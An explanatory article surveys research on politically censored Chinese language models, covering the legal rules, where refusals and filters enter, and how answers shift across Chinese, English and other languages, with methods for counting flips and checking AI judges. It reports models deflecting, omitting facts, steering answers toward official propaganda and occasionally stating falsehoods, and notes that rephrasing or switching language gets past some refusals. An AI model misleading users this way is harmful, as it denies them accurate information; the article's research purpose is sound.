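# How censored Chinese language models answer differently across languages, phrasings and encodings

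## What Chinese models withhold, and where the withholding happens

Several widely used large language models come from Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), ByteDance (Doubao) and Baidu. Chinese law requires these companies to keep certain political content out of what their public services produce. They comply by limiting what a model will say, either through training or with a filter around the model. But the same question can draw a refusal in Chinese and a factual answer in English, and rewording or encoding it can change the response again.

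A common test question is what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, when the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing. In March 2025, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues typed it in Chinese into five chatbot websites for *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a paper for the NDSS 2026 security symposium. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao all blocked the question before any model began to write. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek's R1, a model anyone can download and run, to discuss the square's historical significance, and the model itself apologized and said that it could not answer. On other political questions, R1 usually gives a paragraph of official doctrine. Some websites show the start of a factual answer and then erase it.

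### The rules and the test

The legal source is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and bars content that incites subversion or separatism, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. It also bars false information and calls for accuracy, which can conflict with the other rules when the accurate answer is damaging. Article 17 requires providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. Article 14 requires providers that discover illegal content to stop the output and correct the model by further training. Penalties range from a warning to suspension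 of the service, with prosecution where there is a crime.

These rules apply to services for the public in mainland China. The Measures exempt research that never reaches that public and do not regulate what a user abroad does with a downloaded model. By 31 October 2026, providers had completed filings for 1,245 services and registered another 955 applications that call a filed model, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

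The regulator leaves the censoring to the companies and audits the result. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2* reproduces a Financial Times report of July 2024 on these audits, in which officials put long batches of questions, many of them political, to models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others. Detailed pass marks appear in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted it. The standard lists 31 kinds of risk, beginning with violations of socialist core values, and its assessment method uses three banks of questions:

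| Question bank | Minimum size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for risky content | 2,000 | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

Press accounts tend to conflate these tests. 9to5Mac (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, paired the 95% refusal threshold with the figure of 2,000 questions, though they belong to separate tests. The distinction matters because the third question bank must include questions on China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A model that refused every political question would fail, which gives developers a reason to train approved answers instead of refusals.

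The standard's 90% mark applies to "model-generated content", which a note defines as what the model puts out directly, before any other processing. A company therefore has to change the model itself to meet the mark, because filtering the output of an unconstrained model doesn't count. If the company then releases the same weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) for download, the downloaded model has the same constraint.

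It is harder to show that the rules cause the behaviour. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%, while no model from outside China refused more than 2.8% of the time. The gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general weakness of Chinese models cannot explain all of it. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, was also the only one whose tested version predated the Measures. This suggests that the Measures had an effect, but it is only one model, and Pan and Xu point out that its academic origins could explain the difference.

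### How a constraint gets in

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model processes large amounts of text and its weights are adjusted to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The resulting model can continue almost any text but has no consistent way of responding to users. In post-training, developers train it on instructions paired with good responses, then use reinforcement learning to strengthen the kinds of response they prefer. Models learn to refuse requests such as how to build a bomb at this stage. Finally, the company offers the model through a website or app, where it may add a service filter, which is separate software that checks users' messages and the model's replies.

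A political constraint can enter at any of these points. It may already be in the training text, because decades of censorship have left some events, especially protests, largely missing from the Chinese internet, as Pan and Xu note, while government positions are plentiful there. The 2025 standard also requires providers to sample every data source, reject any with more than 5% "illegal and unhealthy" content, and clean the rest with keywords, classifiers or manual checks. A model trained on what remains may lack some facts. However, Ablove and colleagues consider it effectively impossible to exclude everything objectionable from so much data.

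Post-training can then shape how the model handles the facts it still learned. The standard's suggested measures include "safety fine-tuning", which is further training on examples that human reviewers have approved one by one. A model constrained this way may contain the information but still withhold it.

Service filters catch what remains. The standard calls for automatic checks on what users type, and its assessment method includes a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. An expert working on a Chinese chatbot, cited in CNBC's summary of the Financial Times report, said developers replace problematic answers in real time because it is difficult to stop a model from ever generating them.

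### The forms a withheld answer takes

Refusal is the only explicit form of withholding. A refusal is a statement that the model will not or cannot answer, such as ChatGLM's apology that "as an AI assistant I can only provide objective information".

Deflection avoids the question without admitting it. When Pan and Xu asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng, one Chinese model replied that no official information identified him as a democracy activist, added that everyone should obey the law, and invited the user to provide more context. Pan and Xu class this as refutation because it disputes the premise, but it also fails to tell the user who Wei is. Omission is even harder to notice. An answer to a question about internet censorship in China described how the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" but didn't mention the Great Firewall, the national system that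 blocks foreign websites.

Steering means replacing the facts with the official narrative or framing them with it. An experiment by CEIAS, a Slovak institute for Asian studies, gives a clear example in *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026). When asked how Australia views the international order, Kimi K2.5 wrote one sentence about Australia and then moved on to China's peaceful development under the leadership of the Communist Party.

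The last form is the false statement. One model in Pan and Xu's study described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Such errors are not clear evidence of censorship, because models also make things up about subjects they know little about. Between 6% and 10% of the non-Chinese models' answers were completely inaccurate, and two of the four Chinese models were in the same range, at about 8%. DeepSeek's rate was higher, at around 22%. A falsehood is more likely to have been trained into a model if the model gives the true answer on another try. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen five times, in Simplified Chinese, why the foreign minister Qin Gang had been dismissed. Once it replied that he had not been dismissed and that this was a normal rotation of officials. In the other four runs it cited the official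 report of his dismissal and the accounts of an extramarital affair.

### Two kinds of answer from DeepSeek R1

R1 is a reasoning model that normally writes out its reasoning, where the user can read it, before it answers. Naseh and colleagues found that this reasoning is typically empty when R1 withholds an answer. The marker that closes the reasoning comes directly after the one that opens it, and the reply follows immediately.

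That reply is either steering in a fixed style or a flat refusal. When asked for the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, R1 generated an answer that called Taiwan an inalienable part of China since ancient times and welcomed the prospect of complete reunification, but omitted the movement's history. The question about Tiananmen Square got a refusal.

To measure how often R1 refuses and how often it gives the official line, Naseh and colleagues first had to separate political constraints from the safety refusals that nearly all companies train into their models. An existing collection of prompts about the Chinese Communist Party was little help, because OpenAI's o3-mini-high also withheld answers to about 83% of them. So they took topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet, gathered questions from Reddit, Twitter and a language model, and removed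 questions that any of three American models flagged as unsafe. From the rest, they kept those on which R1 withheld an answer, which left 10,030 English prompts. R1 gave the official line on 97.3% of these and refused the other 2.7%.

This collection includes only prompts that R1 failed to answer, so it cannot show how often R1 withholds in general. To measure this, Naseh and colleagues wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 withheld all 30 answers on 66 of the topics. The lowest rate was two thirds, on the Great Leap Forward, the campaign of 1958 to 1962 that ended in famine.

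DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, contributed to R1's training, yet it withheld answers to only about 13% of the 10,030 prompts. Some of the gap between the models arises because the prompts were chosen for R1's failures, not V3's. But R1 also withheld answers to nearly all of the fresh questions, which suggests that much of the difference is real. Pretraining text alone is unlikely to make such closely related models differ this much, so R1's post-training is the more plausible source.

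### Filters around the model

The websites add another layer of censorship. Over eight days in March 2025, Ablove and colleagues sent 80 sensitive questions to Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, and repeated the whole set five times with web search available. They intercepted and decrypted the traffic to compare what the server sent with what the page displayed. Of the 240 versions of the questions, Baidu-Chat blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14, with slightly more blocks in Chinese than in English.

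An input block acts on the question, before any search or writing begins. Qwen blocked 33 question versions at this stage, each of them in all five runs.

An output block acts on the answer as it arrives. When asked who leads China, the model behind Qwen wrote an ordinary reply naming Xi Jinping. The server sent the reply to the browser, but the page then replaced it with a content security warning. Because these blocks depend on what the model happens to write, the same question can trigger one in some runs and not in others. Across the five services, only 29 of the 349 questions that triggered an output block did so in every run.

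Kimi, Baidu-Chat and DeepSeek also blocked some queries at the search stage, after the results came back but before the model wrote anything. Kimi did this 121 times. By then the links had reached the user's computer, though the page did not show them.

Some refusals in the same traffic came from the models themselves. DeepSeek's model refused 36 times, while the filter blocked 230 questions, but this comparison understates the model's tendency to refuse because questions blocked at the input never reached it. These refusals were also less consistent than the input filter's blocks. A question that drew a refusal was refused, on average, in three runs out of five.

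A test of a website and a test of downloaded weights can therefore disagree. The website will look stricter than the weights wherever a filter hides an answer that the model would have given. On DeepSeek's page, an input block carries no warning and can look like the model's own refusal, and testers can distinguish the two only by inspecting the network traffic. Search also complicates the comparison, because it gives the model material that a downloaded copy does not have. DeepSeek answered 88% of questions when it skipped the search and 22% when it completed one, but the service chose when to search, so the two groups contained different questions.

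A third route is the programming interface, which lets researchers send questions in bulk. Pan and Xu used this route, and warn that it misses things app users encounter, such as the deletion of a whole conversation. CEIAS reached its models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various hosts, some of which may add their own instructions or run altered versions of a model. Running the weights without any surrounding service gives the clearest evidence of what training has done to a model. The four websites that stopped the Tiananmen question at the input did so before it reached their models, so we can't tell from those tests how the models would have replied.

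## When two different answers count as an inconsistency

A model is consistent if it gives the same kind of response to a question when the language, wording or encoding changes but the meaning doesn't. The kinds of response are factual answers, refusals, deflections, steering and false statements. Asking for help with a petition in Toronto is a different request from asking for help with one in Beijing, so a model that treats them differently may be biased but isn't inconsistent in this sense.

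The idea comes from research on factual knowledge. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021), Elazar, Kassner and colleagues checked whether models named the same television network after "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on". A model passed if its answers did not contradict each other, even if both were wrong. A program that always gave the most common answer was perfectly consistent by that standard, although it was right only 23% of the time, and a chatbot that refused every question would also be perfectly consistent.

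*Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) uses a stricter definition of consistency, which requires the model to give the same output to the same query in every language. This works for multiple-choice questions, but open-ended answers about Taiwan in Chinese and English will never match exactly, so testers have to sort responses into categories before comparing them.

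### Counting flips

Suppose a tester asks a model 100 questions in English and then the same questions in Chinese. The model refuses 20 in English and 25 in Chinese, including 10 that it refuses in both languages.

| | Refuses in Chinese | Answers in Chinese | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses in English | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Answers in English | 15 | 65 | 80 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The model refuses 20 of the 100 questions in English and 25 in Chinese, so the two refusal rates differ by only 5 points. But it refuses 10 questions only in English and 15 only in Chinese, which makes the flip rate 25%. With the same refusal rates, the flip rate could be as low as 5%, if every question refused in English were also refused in Chinese, or as high as 45%, if no question were refused in both. The refusal rates alone therefore don't show how many questions flipped.

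A flip rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the model refuses, because a model that almost never refuses has few chances to flip. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) handles this with a statistic called Fleiss's kappa:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, Pₒ is 0.75. Refusals make up 45 of the 200 responses, or 22.5%, so the probability that two randomly chosen responses match, Pₑ, is 0.225² + 0.775², or about 0.65. Kappa is therefore 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Most of the 75% agreement arises because the model answers most questions in either language.

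### What chance alone produces

Models usually choose each token partly at random, so a model can refuse a question in one trial and answer it in an identical one. If it refuses with probability p, the chance of a refusal followed by an answer is p(1 − p), and the reverse order is equally likely. The two trials therefore disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 18% when p is 0.1 and reaches its maximum of 50% when p is 0.5.

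*How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) uses the same expression, averaged over all the problems in a test, to measure consistency across paraphrases. It shows that models with the same overall accuracy can differ widely in consistency. Models with the same refusal rate can differ in this way too. A model that always refuses the same 20 questions out of 100 never flips between identical trials. A model that refuses each question with probability 0.2 has the same average refusal rate, but on average 32% of its answers flip between two identical trials.

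Results much like those in the table above could arise even if language had no effect. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of refusing each of 50 questions each time it is asked, in either language, and always answers the other 50. On average it would refuse 25 questions in English and 25 in Chinese, with 12 or 13 in common, and its flip rate would be 25%.

A model can answer the same question differently from one trial to the next, so a tester has to repeat each version of the question. If the model refuses with probability p in English and q in Chinese, an English trial and a Chinese trial disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two trials in the same language disagree, on average across the languages, with probability p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). The difference is (p − q)². If p is 0.4 and q is 0.6, trials disagree 52% of the time across languages and 48% within them, so a 20-point difference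 in refusal probability adds only 4 points to the disagreement rate. It's better to estimate p and q directly from many trials. Pan and Xu put every question to each model in 100 separate conversations, which is enough to estimate a refusal probability with a standard error of at most about 5 points, if the conversations are independent.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured this noise by giving 876 harmful requests to four open-weight models, including two Qwen models, and running each request five times at several temperatures. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. At temperature 0, which should remove the randomness, 5% to 12% of requests still drew a mixture of refusal, partial help and full compliance, depending on the model. At temperature 1, 13% to 24% did. A request counted as mixed if even one of its five responses differed, so these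 figures are higher than the rate at which two runs would disagree. The study covered harmful requests in general, not Chinese politics.

Political refusals may vary more between identical runs. When DeepSeek's model refused a question in Ablove and colleagues' website tests, it did so in an average of three runs out of five. If each of those questions had a 60% chance of being refused on any run, two identical runs would disagree 48% of the time. The true figure is lower if the model always refused some of them.

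Rewording a question usually changes the answer more than repeating it does. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, gave four models seven equivalent wordings of each question and sampled five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, two answers to different wordings were more likely to differ in correctness than two answers to the same wording. On a test of common misconceptions, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time within the same wording and 17.2% of the time across wordings. Only the 10.6-point difference can be attributed to rewording. The exception was a Llama model on a test where it got about 1% of questions right, which left little room for correctness to vary. The experiment measured correctness, so its figures don't apply to refusals, but tests of censorship could use the same design.

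### Translation, ignorance and policy

A flip that exceeds the noise can still have several causes. One is that the two versions of the prompt differ in meaning. Faghih and colleagues used AI judges to check that their rewordings preserved the meaning, and human annotators agreed with the judges on 97% to 98% of the pairs they reviewed.

Translations are harder to check. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models a 62-item political questionnaire four times each in English, Spanish and French. They then repeated the test with new machine translations, which changed the wording of 55 Spanish items. Of the 13 robust shifts between languages, meaning those that didn't depend on a handful of items, 12 kept their direction and remained robust. Some smaller shifts were less stable. Qwen-2.5, for example,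 was slightly further left economically in Spanish than in French with the first translations, but clearly further right with the new ones. A small difference between languages may well result from the translation, although a large one is unlikely to. The experiment didn't include the Chinese language, so tests that question Chinese models in Chinese need their own check.

Two answers may also differ because the model learned a fact from English text but not from Chinese text, where censorship has left gaps. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) points out that consistency is easily confused with accuracy, because a model that is always right is also always consistent. It therefore sorts pairs of answers by whether both, one or neither is correct, and compares consistency within each group. Elazar and colleagues found that the answers of one version of BERT, an early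 language model, agreed 65% of the time on facts it got right at least once and 48% of the time on facts it never got right.

For political questions, a wrong answer in Chinese and a right one in English are weak evidence of a constraint. An explicit refusal is better evidence, although models sometimes decline to answer because they lack information.

The developer may also have intended the difference. Because the Interim Measures cover only services in mainland China, a company has a reason to constrain Chinese answers more tightly than English ones. A model trained to do that would flip on many questions while following its developer's policy exactly. These flips still count towards the flip rate, which is defined only by what the model does, but they would not show that training had failed to generalise from one language to another.

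Some evidence suggests that Chinese developers have different audiences in mind. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures and found a divide between internationally and domestically focused Chinese models. But we can't tell from a difference between models whether a difference within one model is deliberate.

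### Too few prompts

Small tests can produce large effects that later disappear. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) compared how often models censored questions sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party with how often they censored matched questions about other countries. For example, it matched the Tiananmen killings with the 1970 shooting of student protesters at Kent State University in the United States. A gap of +100 points would mean that a model censored every question sensitive to the Party and none of the matched questions.

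An initial screen used 8 prompts in each group. Frank then screened 46 models with 32 prompts in each group, and several results changed completely:

| Model | Gap with 8 prompts | Gap with 32 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot Kimi K2 | +88 | +9 |
| DeepSeek v3-0324 | +75 | −3 |
| MiniMax | +61 | 0 |
| Baidu Ernie | −50 | +74 |

In the larger screen, 38 models gave usable results, and 29 had gaps within 10 points of zero. Only four had gaps above 20 points: Ernie and Qwen3-8B at +74, Amazon's Nova at +38 and a model from Meituan at +21.

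With 8 prompts, changing one response moves the gap by 12.5 points. The standard error of the gap can be as large as 25 points with 8 prompts and 12.5 points with 32, so Meituan's gap of +21 is much less certain than Ernie's +74.

Frank attributes the early results to noise from the small sample, but adding prompts can't explain all of the change in Ernie's gap. If Ernie's results on the first 8 pairs had stayed the same, the other 24 could have raised its gap to about +63 at most. Either the first screen used different prompts, or Ernie responded differently to the same ones. Repeated trials of each prompt would have helped distinguish these explanations.

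### Judges disagree about evasion

In large studies, another language model usually labels the responses. Refusals are easy to label. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), two AI reviewers coded refusals, and their consensus agreed with human coders with a kappa of 0.94.

Evasion is much harder to classify. Frank had a human and several AI models sort 96 responses into eight categories. The human labelled 16% of them as evasion in line with the Party's position, Claude Haiku 32% and Gemini 45%. Gemini applied this label to 43 responses, and the human agreed on 14. The human considered most of the other 29 partly factual, generic or accurate. When Frank merged the eight categories into three, the AI judges agreed with the human on almost 90% of responses.

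AI judges can also miss answers that humans would flag. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models that accept images as well as text. They used AI judges to flag answers that advanced the government's narrative, and compared the judges' labels with those of three human experts on 200 responses. When Claude Opus flagged a response, the majority of the experts agreed 86% of the time, but Opus caught only 44% of the responses that the experts flagged. The experts also agreed with one another far less about framing than about refusals.

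The judges in the two studies had different categories and instructions, which may explain why their errors run in opposite directions. It also means there is no standard correction, so a tester has to check the judge's classifications against people's on the same kind of response.

Labelling errors matter even if they balance out in the totals, because they create false flips. If a judge mislabels 10% of responses at random, a perfectly consistent model will appear to flip on 18% of questions, by the same 2p(1 − p) calculation. Larsen found that the judge alone caused at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0.

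### What a count of refusals misses

Many tests count only refusals, which avoids having to judge whether an answer is evasive. Pan and Xu, for instance, identified refusals with a list of keywords and a length limit, and measured accuracy separately. When Yang and colleagues tried a keyword method on their own data, it found 73% of explicit refusals but under 5% of the answers that advanced the official narrative.

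A refusal count can therefore understate the flip rate. In the worked example, the model answers 65 questions in both languages. If it answered 30 of those factually in English but gave steered answers in Chinese, the flip rate would be 55%, not 25%. Deflection has the same effect. Liu and colleagues found that Chinese models deflected in 23.0% of their political answers in Chinese and 2.2% of those in English.

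Frank's results for Alibaba's Qwen models show how much refusal and steering can differ. Each model received 16 politically sensitive prompts in Chinese, all worded as accusations or provocations. Gemini scored the answers, excluding refusals, for steering from 1 (neutral) to 5 (pure official propaganda).

| Model | Release | Refusals | Average steering score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 of 16 | 4.33 |
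| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 of 16 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 of 16 | 5.00 |

The Qwen3.5 models refused no prompts in Chinese or English, but every answer they gave in Chinese received the maximum steering score. An audit that counted only refusals would find no political constraint and a refusal flip rate of zero.

The trend over time is less certain than the contrast between the columns. Refusals rose before they fell, and steering was already high in the oldest model. With only 16 prompts, a model that refused 15% of the time could produce no refusals by chance. Gemini tagged two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers as refusal-like because they were short, scripted replies. Nobody checked the 5.00 scores against human ratings, and Gemini had overdetected evasion elsewhere in the study. However, it gave all the models scores of about 1 on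 the matched questions about other countries, so it didn't give high scores to everything.

Yang and colleagues ran a larger, separate test, with 2,412 trials for each of four generations of Qwen models that accept images. Answers that advanced the official narrative rose from 4.8% to 7.2%, 21.4% and then 33.0%. Refusals fell from 9.0% to 5.4% and 2.0%, then rose to 4.6% in Qwen3.5-9B. That model also had a new architecture, so the last step may not reflect a change in political training alone. Even so, both studies found a rise in steering, using different prompts and different judges.

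## The same question in Chinese and in English

In most tests, Chinese models withhold more political information in Chinese than in English, but the size of the difference varies. One model answered every sensitive question in English but refused some in Chinese. Three popular chatbots gave almost identical answers in four languages. In a few tests, the English answers were more constrained.

### Early comparisons

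In 2024, the newsletter ChinaTalk made one of the first comparisons, *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*. ChinaTalk asked four Chinese models open-ended questions about politics, law and history in both languages. It also asked them to agree or disagree with seven statements from a survey of Chinese political attitudes. Where possible, it tested two versions of each model, one approved for use in China and one from Hugging Face, a site that hosts downloadable models. It described the Hugging Face versions as uncensored, but later tests of downloaded models have shown that this can't be assumed.

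In June 2024, Leonard Lin tested Alibaba's Qwen2 for *An Analysis of Chinese LLM Censorship and Bias with Qwen 2 Instruct* and reported over 80% fewer refusals in Chinese than in English on the same questions (quoted in Willison, 2024). Fewer refusals did not necessarily mean more facts, because the replies varied wildly in tone, and some lectured the user or broke into nationalist propaganda.

SpeechMap, a public project by the developer xlr8harder, tested a later generation, Qwen3, in May 2025. Its results appear in *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community. Qwen3's open-weight models censored criticism of China most thoroughly in Chinese, but they also censored it in English and, only in some cases, in Finnish.

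*Alibaba's AI Bias Problem*, published by the China Media Project in October 2025, describes a small test of Qwen3-Omni, a model that accepts speech. Testers asked it three times each in English, Chinese and Danish whether negative international opinion about China was a national security risk. The Chinese and Danish answers openly discussed "public opinion channeling", the state's practice of managing what people read and hear. The English answers kept closer to the leadership's priorities, according to Lingua Sinica's summary under the same title. Nine answers to one question can't show how the model treats English in general, but they do show that English answers aren't always freer.

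### A small language gap in refusals

Pan and Xu ran 100 conversations per question, far more than any of these studies. Their 145 questions came from three sources: events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, events in Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually before it banned the whole Chinese-language site in 2015.

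Pan and Xu asked the questions in Simplified Chinese and in English, except to Baidu's Ernie Bot, which they tested only in Chinese. The language comparison for Chinese models therefore covers only BaiChuan, DeepSeek and ChatGLM, whose refusal rates in Chinese ranged from 10% to 60%. Pan and Xu report that all the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference must have been negligible for the American models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which had a refusal rate of 0% in Chinese.

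Refusal rates differed much less between languages within each model than between Chinese and non-Chinese models. On average, a Chinese model was more likely to refuse a question in English than a non-Chinese model was to refuse the same question in Chinese. A user who switches to English will avoid some of a Chinese model's refusals, but not most.

Pan and Xu made this comparison to test whether the training text alone could explain the refusals. Censorship has left large gaps in Chinese text, so a model that only reflected its training text should refuse more in Chinese. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but not by enough to explain the difference between Chinese models and others. Pan and Xu conclude that the training text may be only part of the cause.

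The method of counting refusals could have affected the measured language gap. It used Chinese keywords and a 100-character limit, so GPT-4o first translated the English answers into Chinese. Human reviewers checked 5% of the translations and found them all accurate. But a refusal with a long explanation can exceed the limit and go uncounted. If models explain their refusals more in English, the count would miss more English refusals and make the gap look larger than it was. The method agreed with human and AI evaluations more than 90% of the time, which leaves some room for such an error.

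The language comparison is also limited to refusals. Pan and Xu checked accuracy against model answers in Chinese, so a model that gave facts in English and the official narrative in Chinese would show no language gap in this comparison.

### Answers in English, refusals in Chinese

Frank's March 2026 results show a sharper contrast in some models. The English set had 32 prompts, covering eight topics, such as Tiananmen and Xinjiang, each at four levels of intensity that Frank calls neutral, pointed, accusatory and provocative. The Chinese set had only the 16 accusatory and provocative prompts. The steering scores, from 1 to 5, cover only the Chinese answers that weren't refusals.

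| Model | Refusals in English (of 32) | Refusals in Chinese (of 16) | Steering score in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1 (Zhipu) | 0 | 3 or 4 | 3.75 |
| GLM-4 (Zhipu) | 0 | 3 | 1.08 |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 0 | 3 or 4 | 1.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0 | 2 | 3.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |

Frank gives two different counts for GLM-Z1 and Phi-4, so the table shows both.

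GLM-Z1 gave detailed and historically accurate answers to all 32 English prompts, including provocative ones about Tiananmen. In Chinese, it refused prompts about Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong. Those refusals can't be due to a lack of knowledge, because the model had supplied the information in English.

The two sets of prompts are not equivalent, since half of the English ones were milder than anything in the Chinese set. This doesn't affect the comparison for the four models at the top of the table, which refused nothing in English and so refused none of the 16 English prompts that match the Chinese ones. But it could explain the entire gap in Qwen3-8B's refusal rates. If its four English refusals all came from the accusatory and provocative prompts, it refused 4 of the 16 matching prompts in each language.

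Three or four refusals in 16 prompts are weak evidence about any single model, but together the top four models refused 11 to 13 times in 64 Chinese responses and never in the 64 matching English ones. Each of these refusals is a flip, so the models' flip rates are between 12.5% and 25% counting refusals alone, without adjusting for chance variation between runs.

One of the four, Microsoft's Phi-4, is American. Microsoft has no obvious reason to train it to follow Chinese censorship rules, yet it refused as often in Chinese as GLM-Z1 did. Frank's explanation is that Phi-4 reacts to hostile wording, while Chinese models react to the topic itself and refuse even neutral factual questions. The table can't be used to test this because the Chinese set contained no neutral questions. It does show that refusing more in Chinese is not by itself a sign of a Chinese political constraint.

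The models differ more clearly in what they did when they didn't refuse. Two people reviewed 128 Chinese responses from four of the models. These covered only 16 different prompts per model, because half of the responses came from a control in which Frank had removed an unrelated component of the models' internal activity. The control made no difference. A response could fall into more than one category.

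| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasion | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% |
| GLM-4 | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% |

The refusal counts here differ from those in the previous table, probably because the reviewers applied their own definitions. The reviewers agreed well on propaganda (a kappa of 0.79) but much less on evasion (0.40), so Phi-4's 59% evasion rate is the least certain of the large figures. Even so, of the two models most alike in refusals, GLM-4 mostly gave accurate answers in Chinese despite its Chinese origin, while Phi-4 mostly evaded the question and repeated Chinese propaganda in only a few answers.

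DeepSeek-R1-7B, a much smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, also gave contrasting results in the two languages. When Naseh and colleagues gave it their 10,030 English prompts, it withheld answers to only 0.29% of them. Frank's reviewers found propaganda in 78% of its Chinese answers. The difference between these figures is not a flip rate, because the two studies used different prompts and definitions, and Frank's Chinese prompts were all hostile. But the difference is very large, and a test in English alone would have suggested that the model had almost no political constraint.

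### Requests for help with political activity

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues compared languages using requests for help instead of factual questions. In each request, a citizen asks for help with a peaceful and lawful activity, such as organising a petition or writing an opinion piece. The requests differ in the place they refer to (China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place), in their potential for collective action and in whether they support or oppose the government. Liu and colleagues first ran all 228 requests, including 12 non-political ones, in English. They then produced a Chinese version from templates with the same structure and gave it to four Chinese models: Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6.

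Collective-action potential affected refusals almost equally in both languages. The models were more likely to refuse a request that helped people organise than one that only voiced an opinion, by 27.1 percentage points in English and 29.2 in Chinese.

The country a request was about mattered less in Chinese than in English. In English, the models were 62 percentage points more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign country. In Chinese, the gap was 18 to 20 points, depending on which of the paper's estimates one uses.

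A gap between two refusal rates can shrink because the model refuses fewer requests about China or because it refuses more about other countries. The estimates are differences between rates, so they don't show which happened or whether the models helped more in Chinese.

Part of the change is a shift from refusal to deflection, which was about ten times as common in Chinese as in English. Liu and colleagues counted a bare referral to official channels as a refusal if it gave no help. The remaining deflections mostly gave some help but hedged it heavily or redirected the user. When they counted these as withholding too, the China gap rose from 18 to 32 points in Chinese and stayed the same in English. Deflection therefore accounts for about a third of the difference between the languages. Even with deflections counted, the China gap was around 30 points smaller in Chinese than in English.

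The Chinese labels are preliminary. Two AI reviewers labelled the answers in both languages, but their disagreements have been resolved only for the English answers. Resolving them raised the English China gap from 58.7 to 62.2 points. A correction of similar size in Chinese would leave most of the 42-point difference in place.

### R1 in Chinese, Korean and Farsi

In May 2025, Naseh and colleagues made the largest comparison of answers across languages, but its design limits the conclusions it can support. They had GPT-4o translate their 10,030 English prompts into Chinese, Korean and Farsi, gave the translations to DeepSeek's R1, and had GPT-4.1 classify the responses.

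| Language | Answers withheld | Refusals, as a share of withheld answers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100% (by selection) | 2.70% |
| Chinese | 99.57% | 0.02% |
| Korean | 81.34% | 0.00% |
| Farsi | 61.16% | 0.08% |

The collection contains only prompts that R1 had failed to answer in English, so the table doesn't show that R1 is strictest in English. A question that R1 answered in only half of its English runs had an even chance of entering the collection. If it entered, it counted as withheld in English, even though R1 might well have answered it in another English run.

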